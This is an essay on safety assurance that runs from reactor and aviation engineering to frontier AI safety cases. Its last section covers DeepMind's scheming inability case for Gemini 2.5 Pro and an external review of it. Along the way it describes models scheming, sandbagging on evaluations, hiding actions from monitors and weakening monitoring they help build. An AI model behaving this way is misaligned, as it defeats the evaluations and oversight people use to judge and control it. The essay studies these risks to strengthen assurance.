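On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station off from the electricity grid. The three running reactors shut down as intended, and backup diesel generators started up to power the cooling. Less than an hour later, a tsunami swamped the generators (Watt-Logic, 2024).

The plant had 13 of these generators, and only one kept supplying power. Two of the others used air cooling instead of seawater and escaped the flood, but this difference in design did not extend to the electrical panels they needed, which flooded.

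Without cooling, three reactor cores melted. The next layer was the containment, but operators needed electricity to monitor it and release pressure safely. The containment leaked, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. One flood had disabled the systems meant to protect the cores and badly weakened the containment needed if the cores melted.

The plant's designers had allowed for a tsunami, so it was not an unknown unknown. But they had assumed a much lower wave, and several protections depended on that assumption. A generator and its panels on a nearby hill would have helped even if nobody had corrected the estimate. They would also have helped if a burst pipe, rather than a tsunami, had flooded the basement.

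### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Independent layers are harder to build out of software, because identical programs given the same input make the same mistake, whereas identical pumps rarely wear out at the same moment. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its main and backup navigation units, which ran the same software, shut down almost together. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) explains that the software came from Ariane 4 and was used in conditions it was not designed for.

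One remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs for the same job and the programs vote on the result. If each program fails one time in 1,000 and the failures are independent, any given two will fail together one time in a million.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment they described in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. From the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated inputs.

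Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, about ten times as many inputs as expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

One reason separately written programs fail together is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two programs both handle the same 99 percent of inputs perfectly, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of failing on any of the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000 overall. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the 1 in a million found by multiplying their overall failure rates. This can happen even if the programmers never communicate, as long as they find the same inputs difficult.

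Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later examined the faults and found that some programmers had made equivalent mistakes. More surprisingly, some different mistakes in different algorithms also caused failures on the same inputs. The researchers concluded that small changes in how the teams worked would do little to prevent this.

The experiment used one problem and student programmers, so its tenfold excess is not a general constant. After supporters of N-version programming criticised it, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* stressed that it had examined one hypothesis, that the versions fail independently. One clear counterexample is enough to show that separate development does not guarantee independent failure, but it doesn't show that diversity is useless. Littlewood and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a second version makes software about ten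 times more reliable, but not much more than that.

Cost used to be the main obstacle to N-version programming, but language models have recently made it cheap to try. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people using them to produce many versions of a program from one specification. However, versions from the same model, or from models with similar training, may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

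### A ceiling on what anyone may claim

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) responds to these problems by limiting the reliability that a plant's owner may claim for software. It sets out the limits in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the seventh issue of its guide for inspectors, which is due for review in December 2026.

Without a strong justification, an owner may claim only that a computer-based system fails no more than about three of every ten times it is needed. With the best justification available today, the limit for a single system is one failure in every 10,000 times it is needed. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says that better methods might support a stronger claim.

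Owners can't easily get around the limit by adding more systems. If four minor systems each failed three times in ten, multiplying those rates would give a chance of less than one in 100 that all four fail together. ONR normally allows a claim of only about one in ten for such a group, because the same software fault might affect several of them.

A claim limit works like a probability reserved for the catch-all hypothesis. However good the evidence, the owner has to plan as if there were still a 1 in 10,000 chance that the software fails when needed. Any further protection the plant needs must come from something other than that software. The exact figure is a judgement, and Littlewood and colleagues note that complex or novel software may justify only a more modest claim. But a general limit has an advantage over separate estimates for each project, because a team that is too confident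 in its own software can't remove the reserve.

### Two legs

To claim anything better than the starting point, the owner needs a case with two "legs", or lines of argument.

The first, production excellence, is a demonstration that the developer built the system well. It covers the specification, the design standards, quality management and tests of every function. People who did not specify or design the system must carry out some of these checks.

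The second leg consists of independent confidence-building measures. A team independent of the supplier examines the finished system, preferably with different methods. It may analyse the code without running it, or run the large numbers of random tests needed for a statistical claim. It also checks whether the specification was adequate, which is the most important check for an overlooked hazard because a program can follow a faulty specification perfectly.

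If the second team finds many faults, the owner must correct them, re-examine the production process, look for similar errors elsewhere, and repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. ONR sensibly requires this because many faults are evidence that the process was poor and may have left others. A very strong leg can reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both must be sound.

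### Sizewell B

The American reactor that Britain was considering in the late 1970s became the basis for Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast. Sizewell B's primary protection system is computer-based and can shut down the reactor. Four channels run identical copies of the software, so one channel can break without disabling the system. This redundancy helps when hardware fails but gives little protection against a software fault, which all four channels would share.

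The plant therefore has a secondary system that does not use computers. A minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary system against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). For example, the plant needs both systems for a fault expected once in ten years, but a single system may be enough for one expected once in 100,000 years.

The safety case required the primary system to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands and the secondary no more than once in 10,000. Multiplying these gives a combined failure rate of one in 10 million demands. ONR explains that the justification for multiplying them relied on the secondary being simple hardware. Engineers can examine a simple circuit far more thoroughly than a large program, and the circuit is unlikely to contain the same kind of mistake. ONR still regards it as an open question whether anyone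 can demonstrate that two complex computer systems are independent enough to justify multiplying their failure rates. It normally expects a simple hardware backup, but will consider two diverse computer systems as a special case.

Later reactor designs have followed this pattern. The designers of the UK EPR, a French reactor design adapted for Britain, added a non-computerised safety system, and ONR required them to show that it was diverse from the computerised ones. In its assessment of Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor, ONR welcomed a hard-wired backup.

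Two systems with different hardware can still share assumptions. If engineers overestimated the temperature at which the fuel is damaged, both systems could work as designed and act too late.

The legs of the Sizewell B case also overlapped in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report that the independent assessors used different techniques from the supplier and produced different evidence, so part of their review became a separate leg. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes one part of this work, the analysis of the code.

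The assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the primary system met its target of one failure in 1,000 demands. They relied on how the supplier had developed it, an analysis of the finished product, and tests. Other experts wanted statistical tests based on a realistic sample of emergencies. For 99 percent confidence that the system met the target, it would have had to pass about 4,600 of these tests without a failure. At about five minutes each, running them one after another would have taken 16 days, plus the work of building a realistic simulator.

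Both sides in the dispute would have claimed the same reliability, but the critics wanted stronger grounds for believing it. Littlewood and colleagues found no objective principle for deciding how much confidence was enough.

### When a second argument helps

Safety engineers call a case with several lines of evidence a multi-legged argument. They hope that if one leg rests on a mistake, another will still support the claim. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare this with using diverse software, which suggests the same caution about shared assumptions. For example, if both legs assume the specification is correct, the second can't remove doubt about it.

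In *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a mathematical model of a safety argument with two legs. One leg was statistical testing and the other was verification, which checks the program against its specification. In a fairly plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt about the claim to a third of its previous level. That gain is worthwhile, but much smaller than multiplying the two doubts together would usually suggest.

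They also found cases in which adding a second leg that fully supported the claim *reduced* confidence in it. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

Engineers are 80 percent confident that a program is safe. They test it and run an analysis tool on it, and the same checking software judges both sets of results. There is a 10 percent chance that this checking software is faulty and passes everything. If the checking software works, a safe program always passes the tests, and an unsafe one passes 5 percent of the time. The analysis often raises false alarms, so a safe program gets a completely clean result only 30 percent of the time, and an unsafe one 2 percent of the time.

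| Evidence | Chance that the checking software is faulty | Chance that the program is safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 80% |
| Clean tests only | 12% | 96.5% |
| Clean analysis only | 31% | 92.6% |
| Both clean | 32% | 93.6% |

Each clean result would raise the engineers' confidence on its own. But a clean analysis is surprising if the checking software works, so it makes them doubt that software, and therefore the tests they had trusted. They end up less confident than they were with the tests alone.

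Littlewood and Wright take no position on how often this happens when experts judge real systems. The lesson of this example is to look for what the legs share. If the analysis had its own checking software, and the engineers knew that software was sound, the same two clean results would make them 99.8 percent confident that the program was safe.

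## Aviation: development rules and learning from service

Britain's nuclear regulator limits the reliability that anyone may claim for software. Aviation regulators certify aircraft that depend on software, and they want each kind of catastrophic failure to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No feasible amount of testing could confirm a rate that low, so they rely on rules about how manufacturers design and develop an aircraft, and on a system for learning from aircraft in service.

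### One in a billion, for each failure on the list

The main US rule is section 25.1309 of the standards for large airliners, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives manufacturers guidance on meeting the revised rule.

Manufacturers list the aircraft's possible failure conditions, such as losing all the cockpit displays, and classify each by the harm it could do. The worse the harm, the rarer the condition has to be.

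| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About once in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | About once in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About once in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About once in a billion |

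Regulators derived the last figure from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. For new aircraft to do no worse, system failures could cause at most one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. Regulators then assumed, more or less arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, so each could occur at most once per billion flight hours.

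Like a nuclear risk assessment, this budget leaves out any condition that nobody has identified.

### Assuming that parts will fail

The FAA treats the numbers as an aid to engineering judgement and generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a failure is rare enough. It also requires a fail-safe design. Engineers must assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely that seems, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. Several failures count as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent, as when a single fire could cut two cables.

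Like a reactor's containment building, this rule gives some protection against unforeseen causes, because an aircraft that can fly safely without one of its hydraulic pumps can do so whatever stopped the pump. But engineers still have to know *how* a part can fail, because a sensor that stops sending readings is a different problem from one that sends believable but false ones.

The FAA lists eleven fail-safe techniques, including backups, physical separation, warnings to the crew, and margins for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". It says one technique alone is seldom enough.

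The 2024 revision added limits on latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. Suppose a backup valve has been stuck for months. The aircraft flies normally, but one more failure could cause a disaster. The FAA acknowledged that its earlier rules did not prevent it from certifying a design that could end up in this state.

Manufacturers must now eliminate hidden failures of this kind where practical. If a catastrophe would take only two failures, and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the probability that the hidden failure is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000. The remaining part may then fail no more than about once in a million hours, because 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 is one in a billion. The new rule forbids reaching the same total with a backup that is broken one time in ten and a main part that fails once in 100 million hours. That seems wise, since the whole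 claim would then depend on one tiny number that may be wrong.

### Software levels A to E

Engineers can estimate how often a pump wears out, but software fails when it meets a situation its developers handled wrongly, not through wear. Engineers once found these design errors mainly by inspection and exhaustive testing, but the FAA accepts that this may be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can determine all the states they might enter.

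Manufacturers therefore use development assurance, planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. For software, the usual guidelines are DO-178C, which an industry committee completed in 2011. A separate safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst failure condition it could cause. Rushby counts the objectives that developers must meet at each level as follows.

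| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

One objective is to show that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. Others concern how thoroughly the tests exercised the code. Suppose a program should sound a warning if an aircraft is low *and* its landing gear is up, but the programmer typed "or" instead of "and".

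- At Level C, the tests must run every statement. A single test with the aircraft low and the gear up does this, and the warning sounds as it should.
- At Level B, the tests must also make every decision come out both ways. The testers add a case with the aircraft high and the gear down. The program stays silent, which is also correct.
- At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The testers have to try a low aircraft with its gear down. The program sounds a false warning, and they find the mistake.

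The strictest level catches an error that the others could miss, but testers measure this coverage against the code that exists. If the programmer had left out the landing gear, the code would contain no landing gear condition to cover. Tests based on the requirements should reveal that omission, unless the requirements also leave out the landing gear.

### Why should a process make software reliable?

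Failures that Level C software can cause are allowed to happen at most once in 100,000 flight hours, and those that Level A software can cause at most once in a billion. The Level A limit is 10,000 times stricter, but DO-178C only raises the number of objectives from 62 to 71 and requires more independent checks. Nobody has shown that this extra work makes software 10,000 times more reliable, and DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to any level.

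The best evidence for the guidelines is the historical record. Rushby wrote in 2017 that nobody had traced an aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development, although some had involved flawed requirements. He added that we don't understand well why the guidelines work. We cannot tell from the record which objectives matter, or how well the same experienced companies would have done without the guidelines. The record is also weaker evidence that the guidelines work for new kinds of software and new ways of writing it.

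Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, tried to recover the reasoning by writing out the assurance case implicit in DO-178C. They kept close to its text and refused to guess at reasons it did not give. For Level D, the main argument looks like this:

- Top claim: the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.
  - Claim: the high-level requirements for the software properly reflect the requirements for the whole system.
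  - Claim: the finished code properly reflects those high-level requirements.
  - Assumption: a separate safety process has supplied adequate system requirements.

Both claims are about correctness, and only the assumption connects them to safety. If the safety process overlooked a hazard, developers could follow DO-178C perfectly and still correctly implement bad requirements.

A confidence argument sits alongside this, covering planning, record-keeping, quality assurance and checks on the tests themselves. Holloway and Graydon found that every difference between Levels B and A belongs in the confidence argument. Level A, the stricter of the two, therefore gives people better reasons to believe the same claims. This fits the idea that development assurance raises confidence that software has no dangerous faults, rather than guaranteeing a particular failure rate.

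Holloway and Graydon could not supply the missing reasons in their reconstruction. At Level D, developers must show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and are traceable to their source. Holloway and Graydon could only assert that this is enough for Level D. The committee that wrote DO-178C had largely agreed on which objectives were needed, but members disagreed about the reasons and even more about which objectives belonged at which level. The argument therefore has a clear structure, but many of its steps depend on expert agreement that nobody has explained.

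### Certifying the first six months

Rushby offers a statistical explanation of how certification could still work. He finds no believable combination of development assurance and testing that would directly establish a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, so he starts from the FAA's qualitative description, that a catastrophic failure condition should not be expected during the entire life of all aircraft of one type.

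Suppose development assurance justifies 90 percent confidence that an aircraft type has no dangerous design faults. It then justifies at least as much confidence that no such fault will cause an accident during the fleet's whole service life. But if regulators certify ten types on this basis, they should expect one to have dangerous faults. They would also like evidence from flying, though flight tests might provide only about 1,000 flights, while a successful type may make 100 million or more.

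Rushby answers that, at the start, regulators need confidence only in roughly the first six months of flights, when few aircraft are in service. Suppose these aircraft make 10,000 flights in that time. As in the earlier worst-case calculation, 1,000 clean test flights justify about 93 percent confidence in those 10,000. If the 10,000 go well, they justify about the same confidence in the next 100,000. Five tenfold steps lead from the 1,000 test flights to 100 million flights.

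This explanation depends on the 90 percent figure, which is still a judgement. It also means that early passengers help supply the evidence that later passengers rely on.

The scheme needs a way to deal with aircraft types that do have faults. Airlines and manufacturers must report incidents promptly, investigators look for causes, and the FAA can order every operator of a type to make a repair or change a procedure. Rushby cites a model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-term safety under plausible assumptions, even if the fleet keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

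The Boeing 787 is an example of this process. Boeing had estimated that its new lithium-ion batteries would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, two batteries failed within nine days, more than 200 times the predicted rate. Nobody died. Regulators grounded the fleet, and Boeing redesigned the battery installation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, then recommended that the FAA make manufacturers justify the assumptions in safety assessments of new technology. The FAA included guidance on this in the 2024 revision.

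### Downer's thesis

The sociologist John Downer, in *Rational Accidents*, argues that engineers should not, in theory, be able to make airliners as reliable as they are. Even the most rigorous assessment can contain undetectable errors, because tests and models have inherent limits. For example, engineers test jet engines by firing dead birds into them, but they have to decide which differences between the test and a real flock matter. If they decide wrongly, a successful test may mislead them.

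Yet airliners are extraordinarily reliable, which Downer attributes to their history. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, and a new model keeps much of what worked in the old one. Thousands of similar aircraft fly every day, so rare faults come to light, often through fatal accidents that investigators study in detail. On this view, the calculations for a new aircraft look accurate because engineers have already found the faults in aircraft like it.

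In an earlier paper, Downer argues that this way of achieving reliability is specific to aviation and does not justify trust in similar calculations for nuclear reactors. The world has far fewer reactors than airliners, and nobody would accept a series of meltdowns in order to learn how to prevent them.

In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) defines an epistemic accident as one that happens because engineers held a belief that was logical and well founded but turned out to be false. He contrasts it with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a normal accident, in which several trivial faults combine, as at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. That exact combination will probably never recur, so engineers learn little from it. A false belief affects every aircraft built on it, so an epistemic accident is likely to happen again until somebody corrects the belief. Downer expects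 more epistemic accidents in highly innovative systems.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot section of the cabin roof tore away. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, was swept out and died. The pilots landed with everyone else alive, though many were injured.

Salt water had seeped between layers of the aluminium skin, corroding them and forcing them apart. This put extra stress on the rivets, and cracks grew around them. Engineers already knew that some early 737s had this problem, but they believed the cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them.

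They also believed that a rupture would be small. Boeing had divided the skin into panels ten inches square, bordered by metal strips called tear straps. If a crack reached a strap, it was supposed to turn, so that a single panel would flap open and release the air pressure harmlessly. The design also allowed for a 40-inch crack across two panels, based on the damage that a broken engine blade might do.

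Those beliefs applied to a single crack in sound metal. On the Aloha aircraft, many tiny cracks at neighbouring rivets joined up, and the resulting tear ran past the straps. The separate protections all depended on the same assumption about how a fuselage breaks.

Downer regards Aloha 243 as an epistemic accident. Sociologists who follow Barry Turner disagree. Turner found that disasters usually come after warnings that people failed to heed, and Aloha 243 is good evidence for that view. The NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage, and criticised the FAA for requiring only some of the inspections that Boeing had proposed. One passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding.

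Downer answers that Aloha said it had complied with the FAA's requirements and that its maintenance was no worse than usual. He adds that real maintenance always looks messier under close examination than it does on paper. This is a fair warning against hindsight, but the earlier signs were still there. The cracks were a known hazard that people failed to control, although engineers had not understood how suddenly many small cracks could defeat the fail-safe design. Better inspections could have prevented the accident even without that understanding.

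Rushby's model suggests another reply to Downer. A service record cannot explain why the first flights of a new type are safe, because the type has no record yet. The 777, Boeing's first airliner with electronic flight controls, flew for 18 years before its first fatal crash. Careful development presumably helped, but Boeing could also learn from Airbus, which had introduced electronic controls on the A320 seven years earlier and had several crashes soon afterwards. The two explanations fit together fairly well, since development rules make early service safe enough to begin and experience then exposes much of what the rules missed. Neither justifies believing a prediction of one in a billion for a radically new design.

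Learning from service also requires companies to keep applying old lessons. In January 2024, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer found it ominous that such a simple and preventable mistake could endanger an airliner.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX had already exposed a more serious failure. Boeing had fitted larger engines to the 737, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

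On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within a few seconds, so it classified the failure in normal flight as major. If Boeing had classified it as catastrophic, the fail-safe rule in section 25.1309 would have prohibited a design in which one faulty sensor could cause it.

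The NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the unwanted movement in a simulator but had not simulated the faulty sensor behind it. In the real flights, the sensor also set off several other warnings, which distracted the pilots as they tried to work out what was wrong.

The hazard was overlooked rather than unknown. Investigators for a US House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. Neither warning led Boeing to reconsider the assumption. Better programming would not have helped, because the software did what its requirements specified.

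Learning from service was also too slow. After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. This decision relied on much the same assumption about pilots. Regulators grounded the fleet only after the second crash. The MAX also shows a risk in gradual design changes, since a manufacturer can treat a new hazard as a small modification to a trusted aircraft.

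The FAA now tells manufacturers to verify that the crew will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to respond in time. It says they should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and consider what happens if the crew responds wrongly or not at all. But the FAA still thinks it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If the warning seems recognisable and the workload is not excessive, manufacturers may assume in their analysis that the crew will respond correctly. The analysis therefore still depends heavily on how hard someone challenges those judgements about the warning and the workload.

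### The Nimrod

The Nimrod lost over Afghanistan in 2006 caught fire shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed the Nimrod safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air duct near a fuel tank.

Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the Nimrod safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption turned work that should have tested whether the aircraft was safe into the paperwork exercise he criticised. BAE Systems left more than 40 percent of the hazards open, meaning it had not shown they were under control, and more than 30 percent unclassified. The Ministry of Defence, which was the customer, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, both failed to stop the case from going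 through.

This hazard was overlooked too. Engineers already knew that fuel can leak and burn on hot metal, and anyone who examined that part of the aircraft carefully could have seen that the fuel and hot metal were close together. A hot-air duct had also burst on another Nimrod in 2004.

Thirty years of flying was real evidence, but it could not justify the assumption. The duct dated from about 1969. Engineers added another hot section to it around 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment around 1989, so much of the record came from aircraft without the full combination of hazards. Even the later flights showed only that no leak had yet caused a disaster by reaching a hot enough surface.

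## Frontier AI safety cases built on behavioural evaluations

Unlike the Nimrod, a new AI model has no service record when its developer decides whether to release it, so most of the evidence has to come from tests. Developers can base a safety case on those tests by arguing that the model cannot cause a certain harm because it lacks a capability the harm requires, which is called an inability argument.

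### How an inability argument works

In their 2025 study of confidence, Barrett and colleagues used a template that Goemans and colleagues had written for a safety case about cyberattacks. In simplified form, part of the argument goes like this:

1. The harm is a serious cyberattack that somebody carries out with the model's help.
2. To be much help, the model would have to be better than an apprentice at finding weaknesses in software.
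3. Testers give the model proxy tasks, which are practice problems that stand in for real attacks.
4. The model scores no higher than the apprentice.
5. So the model lacks the capability, and releasing it gives attackers no important advantage.

This approach has an advantage against unforeseen failures because engineers don't have to list every attack. If every serious attack needs a skill the model lacks, the argument also covers attacks nobody has imagined.

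But step 2 then has to be true of every serious attack. If some attack works without the skill, the argument does not cover it, just as a hazard list can omit a hazard. Step 5 also assumes that the proxy tasks are a good guide to real use. A model may fail them because they are unrepresentative or because it lacks tools it will have later. It may also recognise the test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

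### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. A model schemes if it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The case covers the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. Its main parts, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes them, are:

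- Top claim: the model could not cause severe harm in this deployment, even if it was misaligned.
  - Claim: to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need *both* top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
    - Support for stealth: humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm.
    - Support for situational awareness: expert consensus.
  - Claim: the model lacks top human-level stealth *or* sufficient situational awareness.
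    - Support: it does worse than humans on proxy tasks for stealth, and fails proxy tasks for situational awareness.

Five evaluations test stealth, the ability to act without overseers noticing, for example by checking whether the model can hide its actions from a monitor. Another eleven test situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and its ability to use that knowledge. These eleven check whether the model discovers and uses facts about its own setup.

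If a schemer needs both capabilities, the safety case only requires that the model lack one of them. Testing for both provides limited backup, because both halves of the case depend on the same kind of test. A model that recognised the tests and underperformed could fail both sets, making both results wrong.

Phuong and colleagues listed many of the case's weaknesses themselves, several of which concern oversight. A model might have a superhuman skill, such as coding, that lets it do harm in ways people can't follow. It might act too fast for them to respond, or have more opportunities to do harm than any employee. The company might supervise the model less closely than it supervises its staff, because the model produces too much code to review or because supervision costs money.

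The other defeaters concern the tests. The tasks may be too hard or too specific, so a model could fail them and still be capable of real sabotage. Few people took the stealth tests for comparison, and their results were noisy. The model might also do better with improved tools, or might have been sandbagging. DeepMind considered these defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The case extends only to immediate successors within four months, so it does not cover models from 2026.

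### Six reviewers and four person-months

The external review appeared in April 2026. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, and Bloomfield was one of the authors. Their contact with DeepMind was limited. Phuong clarified the intended top claim before they started, and the company could comment on a draft near the end.

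Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that the group would not settle on one opinion too early. The reviewers then checked the logic, drew their own model of the deployed system, looked for routes to harm, weighed the evidence and wrote arguments against the case. Many of the concerns in the final review had already come up in the first reading, especially from the most experienced reviewers, which suggests that a much shorter review could still be useful.

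The reviewers praised the case for its clear structure and thoughtful evaluations, which DeepMind had made open source. They also liked the choice of an inability claim, because it avoids the harder problem of proving that a model is aligned. They found the case more open about its argument, its reliance on tests and its possible defeaters than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. DeepMind had already raised about half the defeaters on the reviewers' own list.

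They had more trouble working out what the case covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they set their own threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" could mean the DeepMind laboratory or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The case also had no clear rule for when it would expire, even though developers are trying to improve situational awareness and planning, which make a model more useful.

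### Does severe harm require stealth?

The reviewers looked for counterexamples to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, people with access to an important system made a change that the usual checks failed to stop, even though no one needed to be stealthy.

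CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. The top claim covers severe harm of any kind, including accidents like these, although DeepMind could object that its argument is mainly about deliberate scheming. The reviewers understood the broad wording to be intentional, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. CrowdStrike is evidence against that assumption. A misaligned model might also make a similar change on purpose and let people think it was a mistake, which would take some deception but probably not top human-level stealth.

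DeepMind cited thin evidence for this part of the argument. It labelled its support for the claim about human oversight "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy with employees. It cited two sources as expert consensus that situational awareness is necessary, but one of them also describes ways a misaligned model can fail without it, such as exploiting flaws in its training reward.

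The reviewers then worked out routes to severe harm that need neither capability. For example, an engineer lets a coding agent with no hidden goals change the settings of a cloud service, and a colleague approves the change without seeing the danger. When traffic rises, the service collapses, disrupting the hospitals and airlines that depend on it.

A company that deploys a model can also supply some of the capability the model lacks. The model may learn where it is running from the company's instructions, stored memory and documents, and software that links many small actions may make each step of a harmful plan look innocent. The reviewers' diagram of a deployed system had 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, but DeepMind's evaluations mainly tested one of them, the language model.

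### What the failed tests show

The reviewers graded how strongly the evidence supported each step from the test results to the inability claim.

| Claim | Evidence on stealth | Evidence on situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The model does poorly on the proxy tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
| The tasks reflect the capability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model lacks the capability in deployment | Weak | Weak |

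Only two of the five stealth evaluations gave the argument meaningful support. Another required long-term planning, so a model might fail it just because it plans badly. The reviewers counted the remaining two as weak evidence against the claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without detection. Nine of the eleven situational awareness evaluations were variations on one task, so the reviewers thought the set contained only about three different tests.

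The evidence gets weaker at the last step because a harmless model and a dangerous one may both fail the test. A model that can act stealthily only with the memory and tools it has in real use will probably fail a test that leaves them out, just as a model incapable of stealth would. The warehouse robot's tests had the same problem, except that here failing is the reassuring result.

The reviewers reported grades rather than numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two who did this work found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that "the outputs were not directly useful". They recommend it if time permits, which is a modest endorsement of Good's measure and the similar formulas in Assurance 2.0.

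### Three counter-cases

The reviewers wrote three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion, but it doesn't have to show that the system will cause harm.

The first criticises the use of evaluations. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, had tested a narrow range of behaviour, and had not argued that behavioural tests alone were enough to support such a serious claim. Tests for stealth would also stop working once a model was stealthy enough to hide its stealth from them, so the safety case might look just as sound after it had stopped being true.

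The reviewers are less persuasive when they argue that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that black-box testing cannot demonstrate this. Their objection would rule out every safety case that rests on behavioural tests, however good the tests were, so it is little help in judging DeepMind's in particular. They also don't derive the one-in-a-billion target for an AI model used inside a company.

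The second counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind did not specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut it down. AI models are also harder to supervise than employees because they can produce more work than people can read, and thousands of copies of one model share the same weaknesses, like the four identical software channels at Sizewell B. If the model helps write the monitoring software, the monitoring is no longer independent of it.

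In the third, the reviewers argue that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the company that makes it. Developers update models between major releases, so an evaluation of one version may not apply to the next. Someone also has to check that the testing software works, that the staff are competent, and that managers won't weaken safety controls under commercial pressure. Aviation regulators ask for similar evidence about how a manufacturer develops its software.

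This objection is fair to a deployment decision but harsh to a research paper. The reviewers couldn't tell which the safety case was meant to be, because the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory in its safety framework. They chose to judge the case by the standards for a deployment decision.

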